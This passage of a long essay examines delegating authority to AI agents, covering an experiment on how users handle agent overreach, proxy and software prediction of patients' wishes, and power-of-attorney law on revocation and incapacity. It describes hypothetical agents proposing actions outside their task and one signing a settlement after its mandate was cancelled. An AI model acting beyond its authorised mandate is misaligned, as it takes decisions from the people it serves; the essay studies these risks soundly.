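One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model had reviewed each action beforehand. It allowed eight and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group set standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information), they chose whether the agent should act automatically, ask first or never act. Five harmless actions, such as looking up travel times, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

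| Result | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the agent complete most of the necessary actions. The rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably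 save time in such a short session.

The rules protected people poorly mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and 16 of the 35 people did so for all four categories. They set 16 rules to "never" and only 10, about 7 percent, to "act automatically", which gave the agent standing authority. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran under those automatic rules, and users approved the other 133 themselves.

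Choosing "ask" was reasonable for most categories. A ban on spending would have stopped the airport ride along with the lounge pass, and the "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions. No task required private information, so a ban would have done no harm there, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know what would come up that day, so they may have wanted to keep the option of allowing its use.

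It is less obvious why people who wrote rules approved so many of the agent's requests. Comparing them with people who were asked about every action isn't quite fair, because those who had banned a category never saw requests in it and would probably have refused more often than the rest. But even if every action blocked by a "never" rule is counted as a refusal, the rule writers' approval rate is about 58 percent, compared with 40 percent among people who were asked about every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't show that, and the groups reported similar feelings of control.

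Many participants also contradicted what they had said a few minutes earlier. Before the simulated day, they answered general questions such as whether an assistant should read their private messages without being asked. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later set that category to "ask" and received a request for a matching action. They approved 24 of these requests. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, since a $25 lounge pass on the way to a flight is more tempting than an unspecified "add-on". Still, their preferences changed within minutes, with no illness to explain it.

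### Fatigue and other limits of the experiment

Yan's results don't support the obvious explanation of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests with less and less thought because there are so many of them. The people who received the most requests blocked the most overreach. However, the study took participants about 11 minutes on average, so it could hardly have revealed fatigue that builds up over months. If every day of a two-year mandate resembled the simulated one, a user who approved each action would answer about 13,000 requests, and one with typical rules of her own would answer about 8,000. Few people would read the last thousand requests as carefully as they read the first thousand.

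The study was also small and scripted, and nobody could lose real money or have real messages read. The four categories were broad, and more people might have decided in advance if the rules had been narrower. After random assignment had ended, Yan continued recruiting for the group that wrote rules, so its later members may have differed from everyone else. Results were similar among participants recruited before that change, with gaps of 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of them wrote rules.

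Yan defines overreach by the task the user set, not by what the user wants. Someone who approves a $25 lounge pass has consented to it in the ordinary way and may be glad to have it, so the 133 approvals can't be counted as violations of users' wishes. They do show that "ask" is a weak way to keep an AI agent to its original task, which matters if the agent is good at proposing things that sound useful.

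### Deciding early and deciding late

People who write living wills do decide in advance, but often in words that are too vague or that don't fit the case. Yan's experiment shows a different problem. Most participants declined to decide in advance and then were easily persuaded at the time. The hospital patients who preferred to leave resuscitation to others differ from these participants because they were choosing someone else to decide. A user who chooses "ask" leaves the decision to herself on a later day, when she may be in a hurry.

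A healthy principal can still benefit from waiting to decide until the choice arises. She will see the actual offer, and she may find out what she wants, since the experience of labor and illness suggests that people learn some things about their preferences only when they face the choice.

Unlike a patient with a living will, a user can also see how the agent applies her instructions and then correct them. If her rule for the electricity bill blocks a legitimate payment in March, she can change it before April. Advance decisions should therefore work best for frequent, similar and fairly low-stakes acts, where the principal can learn from the first few. Yan suggests that after a user has repeatedly approved messages to one person, the system could propose a rule allowing messages to that person alone, for her to accept or reject.

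The woman's three decisions give her no such practice. She may settle one claim in ten years, change a life insurance beneficiary once and have one disabling stroke. The AI agent can ask her about the first two while she is well. The stroke is harder because the agent can't rely on asking her afterward, so she has to decide beforehand anything she wants settled for that period. The evidence favors a few plain instructions, such as paying her brother's rent, with detectable triggers and reasons that will still hold when she is ill.

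### What would settle the matter

No study has yet followed people for a year or two after they gave real AI agents authority over their own money. A useful trial would randomly assign several thousand users to approve each important act, to write broad rules like Yan's, or to write narrow rules after seeing examples of what those rules would allow. It would need to include decisions that nobody mentioned at the start, since rules that work for electricity bills might fail for insurance claims.

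The main measure should be whether people endorse a decision once they know the facts. Researchers could contact users soon after each decision, explain what the AI agent did and what the alternatives were, and ask whether they would have chosen the same. They should ask again months later, because people tend to accept what they can't undo. For a sample of important decisions, researchers could also ask users to choose before seeing what their advance instruction would have done. Comparing the user's choice with the instruction's would show how often instructions had gone out of date, without counting every passing change of mind.

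If users endorsed decisions made under narrow rules as often as decisions they made themselves at the time, the case for settling matters in advance would be much stronger, at least while they were well. Incapacity would need a separate study. Most people who lose capacity permanently can't say whether others followed their wishes, but some patients lose it for only a few weeks, for example in delirium. Researchers could ask patients to write instructions before a risky operation, then ask those who became confused and recovered which instructions they were glad someone had followed.

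## Can a proxy decide as the person would have?

Even good instructions leave gaps, and someone else then has to decide. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lack capacity when a key medical decision comes up. If the patient's own instructions don't settle the decision, the next step in the orthodox order is substituted judgment. The usual argument for asking a relative is that the relative knows what the patient would have chosen. Researchers have tested whether relatives do know, and more recently whether software can do better.

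### Guessing a relative's answer

An incapacitated patient can't tell researchers what she would want if she were competent, so they ask competent people about hypothetical illnesses. Each patient says whether she would accept a treatment if she could no longer decide for herself. Her proxy, whom most studies call a surrogate, separately predicts her answer. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for a few months after a major stroke, needs a machine to breathe and is unlikely to wake up, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

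*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that compared proxies' predictions with patients' own treatment choices. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. Across 19,526 paired answers, proxies predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 percent of the time. Proxies chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy.

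Later reviews give similar figures, though the finding about conversations is less settled. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports median agreement of 71 percent, with results ranging from 33 to 100 percent. Two of the studies it covers did find a benefit from discussion. In a 1994 study, prior discussion was associated with a 29 percent increase in accuracy, and in a 1997 study, proxies did better after hearing the patient discuss her values with a researcher. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such discussions seem mainly to make proxies less likely to say they don't know. This does not help the patient if the proxies guess wrong with more confidence instead.

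Some proxy errors have little to do with not knowing the person's wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not fully set aside their own, and that some wrong answers may reflect a different attitude to risk. In real hospitals, proxies may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 percent of proxies focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences.

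A score of 68 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a stranger would do. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of stroke decisions with the same main title as the 2006 review, gave 200 patients a hypothetical choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Proxies predicted the patient's answer correctly 96 percent of the time, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for everyone would have scored 97.5 percent. The proxies identified one of the five patients who would have refused it. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the study's four scenarios.

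*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared proxies' predictions with those of a rule based on what most Americans want. The rule used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it gave her at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and proxies in the same scenarios were right in 78.4 percent, so knowing the patient gave proxies no measurable advantage. However, the comparison left out scenarios that opinion polls didn't address, and the researchers had to decide how the rule applied to vague words such as "unlikely".

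### Why people appoint relatives anyway

Most of the hospital patients in the SUPPORT and HELP studies wanted their family and doctor to make the final decision about resuscitation, rather than have their own stated preferences followed. But in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that only 21.8 percent of patients still gave priority to involving their family once researchers told them that proxies often don't know what patients want.

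The two results may not conflict, because they come from different questions. A woman might appoint her husband because she thinks he knows her wishes, or because he will have to live with the outcome. In the first case, evidence about accuracy could change her mind, and her consent to his deciding is less well informed if nobody gave her that evidence. If she simply wants him to decide, how well he predicts her wishes hardly matters.

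### A model of one patient

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a program that would predict an incapacitated patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics, such as age, sex and religion. Critics objected that such statistics may have nothing to do with the patient's own values. Earp and colleagues responded by proposing the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, a large language model fine-tuned (trained further) on text by or about one patient. Developers could use her health records, past treatment decisions, questionnaires, emails, blog posts, social media activity, purchases and browsing history. They could give medical material more weight by training the model on it more times.

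In one example, S, a 26-year-old woman, is in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Surveys might show that most women like her would refuse continued tube feeding, while her own writing suggests that she would accept it. Her doctors and family could use the personalized patient preference predictor (P4) to estimate which treatment she would prefer, how strongly, and how much she would want her family involved.

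Earp and colleagues want the P4 to inform human decision-makers, not replace them. Ideally the patient would agree to its use beforehand and choose which data it may use. If she hadn't, her proxy might consent for her. Rid and Wendler had considered giving their own program a stronger role, in which its prediction would stand unless someone had a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

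*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had served as proxies. Twenty-one supported the idea of a tool that predicts a patient's preferences, but many thought that proxies, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how to decide. The other five would not use one because they had decided by the patient's best interests. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. The worry about bias has some basis. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often underdocument the preferences of marginalized patients, which leaves a predictor less to learn from.

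Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they had not yet completed and formally tested a personalised patient preference predictor (P4). Critics doubt that a P4 would capture the individual patient's preferences. Starke and Jox warned in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024) that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the views most common in its original training data, even if the patient held the opposite view.

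In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if a patient once wrote to a friend about life support, her family would do better to read the message itself than to consult a model fine-tuned on her writing, because fine-tuning strips away the message's date and context. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still answer, possibly in her style, from patterns in other people's writing. Marchegiani would instead have software search the patient's files and show the family her relevant statements word for word.

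That is a good reason to show families the evidence, but the dilemma leaves out a middle case. Ten years of small decisions might reveal how much risk someone tolerates, even if no single message is worth quoting. Researchers can test whether a language model can find such a pattern.

### Scores against baselines

Starke and Jox later helped build a predictor, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025). It used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. It relied on other machine-learning methods, not a language model. The best accuracy was 70.6 percent, and all three versions of the predictor did better than the participants' partners. How good that accuracy is depends on how evenly opinion was divided. If 65 percent of people wanted resuscitation,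 answering "yes" for everyone would be right 65 percent of the time.

The largest comparison with such baselines covers everyday attitudes and choices. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. Correlation measures how well the twins reproduced the differences between people.

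| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model given no information about the person. The 500 answers improved correlation more than accuracy, so the twins did capture a little of what was particular to each person.

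Newer twins have done better on a different test. Kinzinger and Hartmann (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household panel and tested the twins on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent and the best correlation was 0.590. Better models may account for part of the improvement. But the held-back questions came from the same panel as the information about each person, whereas Peng and colleagues used entirely new studies, which are more like an unforeseen decision.

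Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe a study by J. S. Park and colleagues, who gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The researchers divided each model's accuracy in predicting a person's answers by how consistently that person repeated them two weeks later. On a general social survey, the models scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for models that had only demographic facts. On economic games, which are closer to decisions about money, they scored only 0.66. Marchegiani adds that these models had access to the whole interview when they answered, so the result may not carry over to a model fine-tuned on years of email.

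Changes of mind also limit how accurate any predictor can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that about 30 percent of patients change their preferences unexpectedly. If so, a proxy who knew exactly what his wife wanted last year might be right only about 70 percent of the time today, which is close to what proxies already achieve. Earp and colleagues credit the bioethicist Scott Kim with suggesting that proxies may have reached the upper limit of accuracy.

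An AI agent that manages someone's money should be easier to test, because the principal can usually answer. Before each question, the agent could record the answer it expects her to give. After a year, researchers could check how often those predictions matched her answers, and compare their accuracy with that of the most common answer among users, a guess based on demographic facts and a relative's guess. They would need to look separately at the questions where she departed from the most common answer, because knowing her makes a difference only in those cases.

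### A correct guess about the settlement

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should decide the same way. An AI agent acting for a competent principal also needs her permission to act on its answer to the factual question.

In decision (a), the insurer offers to settle the claim. Suppose the AI agent has read years of the woman's email and correctly predicts that she would accept $1,700. If it had shown her the offer, she would have signed within the hour. Her sister could have predicted this just as accurately, but nobody would think that this entitled the sister to sign the release.

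Unlike the sister, the AI agent has a mandate, but predicting the principal's choices accurately doesn't widen it. Even an attorney's duty to follow the principal's known expectations governs only how he uses the authority he already has. If "deal with the companies" doesn't cover giving up a claim, the agent has no authority to give one up, even if it correctly predicts that she would.

She could look at the $1,700 and say she would have done the same, but that would be a new decision to approve what the agent had done. Before the agent signed, she could have asked the insurer a question, held out for $2,000 or refused because she was in a bad mood.

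Even if only the money mattered, the AI agent would seldom have reason to rely on its prediction while she was a message away. Suppose that reading the offer costs her $2 worth of time and that a settlement she would have refused costs her $500. If *p* is the probability that the prediction is right, skipping the question pays only when

(1 − *p*) × $500 < $2,

so *p* has to exceed 99.6 percent.

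But she could authorize the AI agent to act on predictions. She might write, "Accept any settlement under $2,000 if you are at least 90 percent sure that I would." The agent would then have authority to accept the $1,700, because she had made its confidence a condition of acting. Defenders of stated limits would object that no insurer could check such a condition. Whether she really agreed to it would depend on the wording and on what she knew about the agent's record, including how often a much simpler method of guessing would have been right. A survey showing that most people like the idea of predictors would not be evidence that she had agreed to one.

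### Predicting a choice and making one

A prediction of what a person would choose, however accurate, is only evidence of her choice. This counts against a bolder defense of the AI agent, which holds that an accurate enough prediction is her choice and that no further permission is necessary. Kim questioned the focus on accuracy in 2014, and Funer and Hempeler develop the objection with a distinction from Buchanan and Brock, for whom advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Someone who signs a directive gives evidence of what she wants, but she also makes a decision, much as someone who says "I promise" makes a promise.

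Other critics had argued that a machine can't respect a patient's autonomy because it can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues replied in 2024 that nobody demands this of relatives. If a husband correctly reports that his wife would refuse dialysis, doctors don't ignore him just because he can't explain why. That seems right, but it shows only that the husband and the P4 can both be good sources of evidence. The group has since agreed that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, and accepts that a patient's deliberate instructions carry more weight than a prediction.

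The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the latter. If a patient always refused intravenous drugs because of a morbid fear of needles, they think the P4 should discount the fear. It would then sometimes recommend a treatment that the patient would have refused, and that recommendation could hardly count as her choice.

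A prediction of someone's choice, however accurate, is not a choice made by that person. If a friend knows for certain that a diner will order the fish, the diner still hasn't ordered. Researchers could study how much this difference matters to people by telling them that an AI agent had correctly guessed what they wanted without asking, and recording whether they felt wronged. Many might not mind this for a broadband contract but mind a great deal for the beneficiary of their life insurance. Their answers would help a company decide when its product should ask the user.

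### Approving the predictor in advance

One way to give predictions more authority is to have the person check them while she still can. In *Beyond presumed autonomy* (2025), the critical-care doctors Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya propose a predictor-assisted living will. A competent person would formally consent to the use of a personalized patient preference predictor (P4), then confirm that the resulting living will matches her values, including as they change. The doctors think handing a patient's autonomy to a P4 without such checks would probably be wrong, and call it "AI paternalism". Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style make a related proposal, in which the P4 would fill in an ordinary advance directive for the person to edit and approve.

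These proposals can produce two kinds of consent. If the P4 predicts that a woman would refuse a feeding tube in a permanent coma, and she reads this and agrees, the refusal becomes her own instruction. It no longer matters how the software arrived at it. But if she also lets the P4 answer questions she never saw, she has approved a method, which she trusts because of how well it did on the questions she checked.

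A short check supports only limited trust. Suppose an AI agent shows the woman in the running example twenty sample decisions about her household, and she agrees with all twenty predictions. An agent that was wrong 14 percent of the time would still pass that test about once in twenty attempts, since

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Twenty correct predictions about bills and contracts are also weak evidence about kinds of decisions the sample left out, such as a settlement. She may also approve suggestions too easily, as the people who wrote their own rules did in Yan's experiment. Answering some of the questions before she sees the predictions would help.

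### Appointing a chatbot

*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, considers patients who appoint an AI system as their health-care agent. A "roboagent" is a chatbot with authority to make medical decisions once the patient loses capacity. It might be a personal AI companion, or a chatbot with no training on the patient's values and preferences. The essay discusses problems of bias, consent and family trust and the effect on doctors, and calls for clarity about the agents' legal status.

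A patient who appoints an untrained chatbot as her proxy has authorized it as clearly as she could have authorized her brother, so if the appointment is valid, the chatbot's authority can't come from knowing her. It would have to decide by what is good for her, or by what most people want. She might sensibly choose it because she has no family or wants to spare her family the decision, but nobody could then defend its decisions as the ones she would have made. An AI companion that had talked with her every day for years might predict her wishes far better, but it would have no authority over her treatment unless she had appointed it.

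Predictions become more useful after the woman's stroke, when she can no longer weigh a settlement and asking her may not help. Suppose her sister has lawfully taken over her finances and has to choose between expensive home care and continuing to pay their brother's rent. The AI agent could show the sister dated emails in which the woman discussed either one, and add its own prediction along with how often its earlier predictions had been right. The sister might give that a lot of weight, but she would make the decision and could explain it to her brother.

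## Can a mandate be ended in time?

Defenders of all five views rely on the principal's power to withdraw, but a withdrawal takes time to arrive. It has to reach the AI agent, the companies the agent deals with and any other software working for it, and the principal has to be well enough to send it. Courts and legislatures have faced most of these problems with people who act under powers of attorney.

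### How a power of attorney ends

Under section 110 of the 2006 uniform act, a power of attorney ends when the principal revokes it, when it reaches any end date it states, when its purpose is accomplished, or when she dies. It also ends if the attorney dies, loses capacity or resigns and the document does not provide for a replacement. The principal's incapacity ends it only if the power is not durable.

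Age alone does not end a power of attorney. Unless the document sets an end date, a power signed twenty years ago is still valid, and NCCUSL comments that it does not become "stale". Payment mandates for AI agents do expire with time, often after an hour.

The common law adds a less definite way for authority to end. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an attorney's actual authority stops when circumstances change so much that he should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree to his acting for her. If he is looking for an apartment for her in Boston and learns that she has taken a job in Seattle, he should stop looking, even if she forgot to tell him. An AI agent could follow this rule only if it recognized which changes in the principal's life mattered.

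A principal can generally revoke a power of attorney just by telling the attorney. Some countries require more, according to the *Toolkit on the law applicable to the Existence, Extent, Modification, Withdrawal* (2022) from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), which works on legal rules for cross-border cases. If a notary had to certify the power, a notary may also have to certify its revocation, though some legal systems accept a spoken statement or a video in an emergency.

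Signing a new power of attorney does not cancel an old one unless the new document says so. NCCUSL gives the example of a principal who gives one attorney broad authority over her real estate and later authorizes someone else to sign the closing papers for a property in another state. She wants both to have authority, but automatic cancellation would remove the first attorney by accident. Some other legal systems presume that a new appointment ends the earlier one unless it is supplementary.

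The American default seems risky for AI agents. Someone who tries a second household agent may stop opening the first one's app without ending its access to her bank account and email. One agent could then hold out for $2,000 from her insurer while the other accepts $1,700. A company setting up a new mandate could ask whether she wants to end any others, which would take her a few seconds.

### Acts before the news arrives

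An attorney can still bind the principal after she revokes his authority. Under the act, he does so if he acts in good faith and does not actually know that his authority has ended. Even if he knows, he can bind her if the outsider he deals with does not. The same rule applies after her death. If her cousin is her attorney and sells her shares the morning after she dies, before he hears of her death, her heirs have to accept the sale.

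The rule puts this risk on the principal, who is usually best placed to reduce it. She chose the attorney, she gave others a reason to deal with him, and she is the first to know that she has changed her mind. Without the rule, a careful buyer would call her before every transaction, so she would gain little from appointing an attorney. Outsiders are already wary of powers of attorney. In a national survey that NCCUSL cites, 63 percent of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting others to accept one, and 17 percent reported frequent difficulty.

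The common law protects outsiders slightly less than the act does. Protection under the act depends on what the outsider actually knew, whereas under the Restatement apparent authority lasts only as long as the outsider can reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

Warren Roberts, a doctor, lost a case on this point in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (*Roberts v. Pacific Spine Specialists, LLC*, 2017). On October 17, 2014, he authorized his lawyer to settle his lawsuit with neither side paying the other. On October 20 he emailed the lawyer, "Please do not dismiss case until we have a chance to discuss this." The defendants accepted the offer before anyone told them of a change. The court held Roberts to the settlement because the defendants still had every reason to believe the lawyer had authority, and they had no duty to check again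 before each message. It did not decide whether the email had revoked that authority. The decision is not binding precedent, but it applies the Restatement's rule directly.

### A settlement at 2:15 in the morning

Suppose the woman in the running example had given a mandate that clearly covered settlements, but cancelled it on the day her insurer made its offer.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
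| January 5 | She activates the mandate, and the insurer receives confirmation that the AI agent may settle claims for her |
| August 10, 9:00 a.m. | The insurer offers $1,700 |
| August 10, 9:40 p.m. | She finds the second damp patch and cancels the mandate in the app |
| August 11, 2:15 a.m. | The AI agent, which is still running, accepts the offer and signs the release |
| August 11, 8:30 a.m. | The company's system passes on the cancellation, and the AI agent stops |
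| August 12, 10:00 a.m. | The insurer reads a notice that the mandate has ended |

If a human attorney had signed at 2:15 without seeing her message, she would be bound, because neither he nor the insurer knew she had withdrawn. The result would be different if one or both of them had known.

| Who knew when the attorney signed? | Is she bound to the insurer? | Has she a claim against the attorney for signing after she withdrew? |
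|---|---|---|
| Nobody but her | Yes | Probably not |
| The attorney | Yes | Yes |
| The insurer | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Both | No | Yes, for any loss he caused |

The third row is doubtful because the act protects an attorney who signs in good faith, but an insurer that knew the woman had withdrawn could hardly claim that it acted in good faith too. The Ninth Circuit contrasts Roberts's case with a 1938 Oregon case, in which a defendant's lawyer agreed to a judgment for the full amount the plaintiff wanted. The plaintiff knew that the defendant objected, and the court set the judgment aside. So the best thing the woman could have done at 9:40 p.m. was to send the insurer a copy of her cancellation.

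Applying these rules to software means deciding who has to know about the cancellation. If the law treats the AI agent as an instrument, there is no attorney whose knowledge could matter, and the acceptance is hers, like a letter she has mailed and can't get back. If the company is her attorney, much depends on when it learned of her cancellation, which had been on its server for more than four hours when the AI agent signed.

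When an outsider relying on a notarized power is a business that works through employees, the act treats it as knowing a fact only once the employee handling the transaction knows it. The act gives attorneys no such excuse, and courts should be slow to create one for companies that run AI agents. The company decides how quickly a cancellation in its app reaches its agent, and it would have less reason to shorten the delay if the delay protected it from liability. The rule for outsiders should also be reconsidered once insurers use software to settle claims, because there may be no employee handling the transaction.

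She stopped consenting at 9:40 p.m., whatever the legal position. Human attorneys can also act before they learn that consent has been withdrawn, but they do less in that time. Her cousin would have slept through most of the eleven hours before the AI agent stopped. At two commitments an hour, an agent would have made more than twenty in that time.

### From ending at incapacity to surviving it

The woman can cancel in August because she is well. Under the older common law, a stroke that left her without capacity would have ended her attorney's authority automatically. The Restatement explains that a person can act through an agent only if she has the capacity to do the act herself at that moment. This rule protected people from attorneys they could no longer control, but it also took the attorney away just when they needed one.

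Hook and Johnson (2009) report in *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act* that in 1954 Virginia became the first state to let a power of attorney survive incapacity, provided the document expressly said so. The Uniform Probate Code of 1969 and a uniform act on durable powers in 1979 spread the idea, and by 2009 every state had a statute on durable powers. Virginia has since reversed its default, following the 2006 Uniform Power of Attorney Act, and a power now ends at incapacity only if the document expressly says so (Code of Virginia, *Power of attorney is durable*). Hook and Johnson still advise people to state in the document that the power is durable.

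A power of attorney that doesn't mention incapacity would therefore have ended if a stroke incapacitated the principal in 1950, but would continue today. The rule changed because lawmakers changed their view of what most people want. The commissioners' assumption that most principals want to avoid a court-appointed guardian is plausible when a daughter holds the power. It is a much weaker reason to extend the authority of an app that someone connected to their bank account to avoid paperwork.

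Some people want a "springing" power of attorney, which takes effect only when they lose capacity. In a 2002 survey, 23 percent of lawyers said their clients preferred springing powers, 61 percent said their clients preferred powers that start immediately, and 16 percent saw no trend. NCCUSL suggests that people who choose springing powers want privacy and hope never to need someone to act for them.

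Someone then has to determine that the principal has lost capacity. She can name a person to do this, including the attorney, and the act gives that person access to her medical information for this purpose. If she names nobody, a physician, or in some states a psychologist, can make the determination in writing. If she is missing or detained, a lawyer, a judge or a suitable official can make it. An AI agent that sees only her bank statements and unread messages could detect signs of a problem, but under these rules it could not make the determination.

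A court can still appoint a guardian for a principal who has a durable power of attorney. The principal can use the power to nominate a guardian, and the court will normally appoint her nominee. The attorney then has to answer to the guardian as well as to her. Under the 1979 act, a guardian could revoke the power as she could have herself. The 2006 act leaves that decision to the court, so the attorney keeps his authority unless the court limits or ends it. NCCUSL wanted to respect the principal's choice of attorney and to discourage relatives from seeking guardianship only to remove him.

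### Four months with nobody watching

In decision (c), the AI agent's authority would continue for four months after the woman's stroke if the modern default for powers of attorney applied. She may no longer have the capacity to revoke it. According to the HCCH, some legal systems let a person without capacity end a power through words or behavior that reveal a serious misunderstanding with her representative. An authority then generally has to step in to protect her. Telling an app to go away might count, but somebody would have to see her do it.

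Relatives often know who a human attorney is, but they may not know that an AI agent is paying someone's bills, since everything seems to be in order. The act lets relatives and caregivers ask a court to review an attorney's conduct, but they can't request a review of an arrangement they don't know about.

The act's rule on resignation suggests a partial remedy. An attorney who resigns after the principal has lost capacity must notify her guardian, if she has one, and any co-attorney or successor. If there are none, he must notify her caregiver, someone else with sufficient interest in her welfare, or a public agency that protects vulnerable adults. A company that runs AI agents could accept a similar duty. The woman would name her sister when she signed up, and the company would contact the sister if the woman stopped responding to messages that needed an answer.

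Her sister would then need the authority to act. If she holds a durable power that covers the woman's accounts, she could instruct the AI agent or cancel its mandate. Otherwise she would probably have to apply for guardianship. Once a guardian is appointed, the 1979 rule would suit AI agents better than the 2006 one. A judge has reason to hesitate before removing a person the woman chose and trusted, but a guardian should be able to cancel an AI agent's mandate without a court hearing.

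Expiry can also cause harm. If nobody steps in, the mandate ends in the twenty-fourth month, the mortgage payments stop, and the woman may lack the capacity to sign another mandate. A springing power in reverse would be better, with the AI agent's authority shrinking at incapacity. Once her sister or a physician had confirmed the incapacity, the agent could no longer make new contracts or settle anything, but it would keep making a short list of payments until a human with authority took over. The woman would have to agree when she signed that these payments could continue for a while past the end date.

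### Ulysses contracts

In a self-binding directive, a person agrees in advance to compulsory psychiatric treatment in a future crisis and tells her doctors to disregard her refusal then. It is also called a Ulysses contract, because in the *Odyssey* Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that, unlike an ordinary directive, a self-binding directive can't be revoked in the circumstances it was written for.

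People have proposed such directives since the 1970s, mostly for bipolar and psychotic disorders. A woman with bipolar disorder may know from experience that in a manic episode she refuses medication, spends her savings and ruins friendships, and afterwards wishes someone had stopped her. Most laws let doctors treat her against her will only when she has become dangerous, which is too late to prevent much of the damage. A directive lets her set an earlier threshold for treatment.

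Some objections concern freedom. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* reports that Dresser has called these contracts "self-paternalism". It also reports an argument that they should be void because a patient would give up the liberty that made her signature valid. A defender can answer that people give up some liberty whenever they make a binding promise, but most promises don't authorize anyone to physically restrain and inject them.

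The practical objection is harder to meet. The directive is useful because it allows early treatment, but the person may still have capacity early in an episode. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies this as the main concern holding back a widely accepted model. If she is still competent, her refusal is a change of mind, and both Dworkin and his critics hold that it should prevail. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes proposals for contracts meant to apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent, for instance when someone with an addiction wants to give in to a craving. Those contracts are much harder to defend because they would override a competent refusal.

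The Netherlands has provided for self-binding directives in law since 2008 and revised the rules in 2020. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) describes the safeguards. Someone has to assess the person's capacity when she writes the directive, which Dutch law does not require for other advance directives. She must specify when it applies, what care she wants and for how long, when the document expires, and whom to contact. Before doctors can treat her against her will, a second, independent psychiatrist has to review the case and a judge has to authorize the treatment.

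Very few people have completed a self-binding directive. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven people who had one, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals saw greater autonomy as the main benefit. One patient said that doctors could now admit her before she became a danger, a threshold she never reached. A psychologist recalled a patient whose hospital stays could last twice as long when she waited for medication. The policy expert had seen people continue treatment voluntarily because the directive gave them peace of mind.

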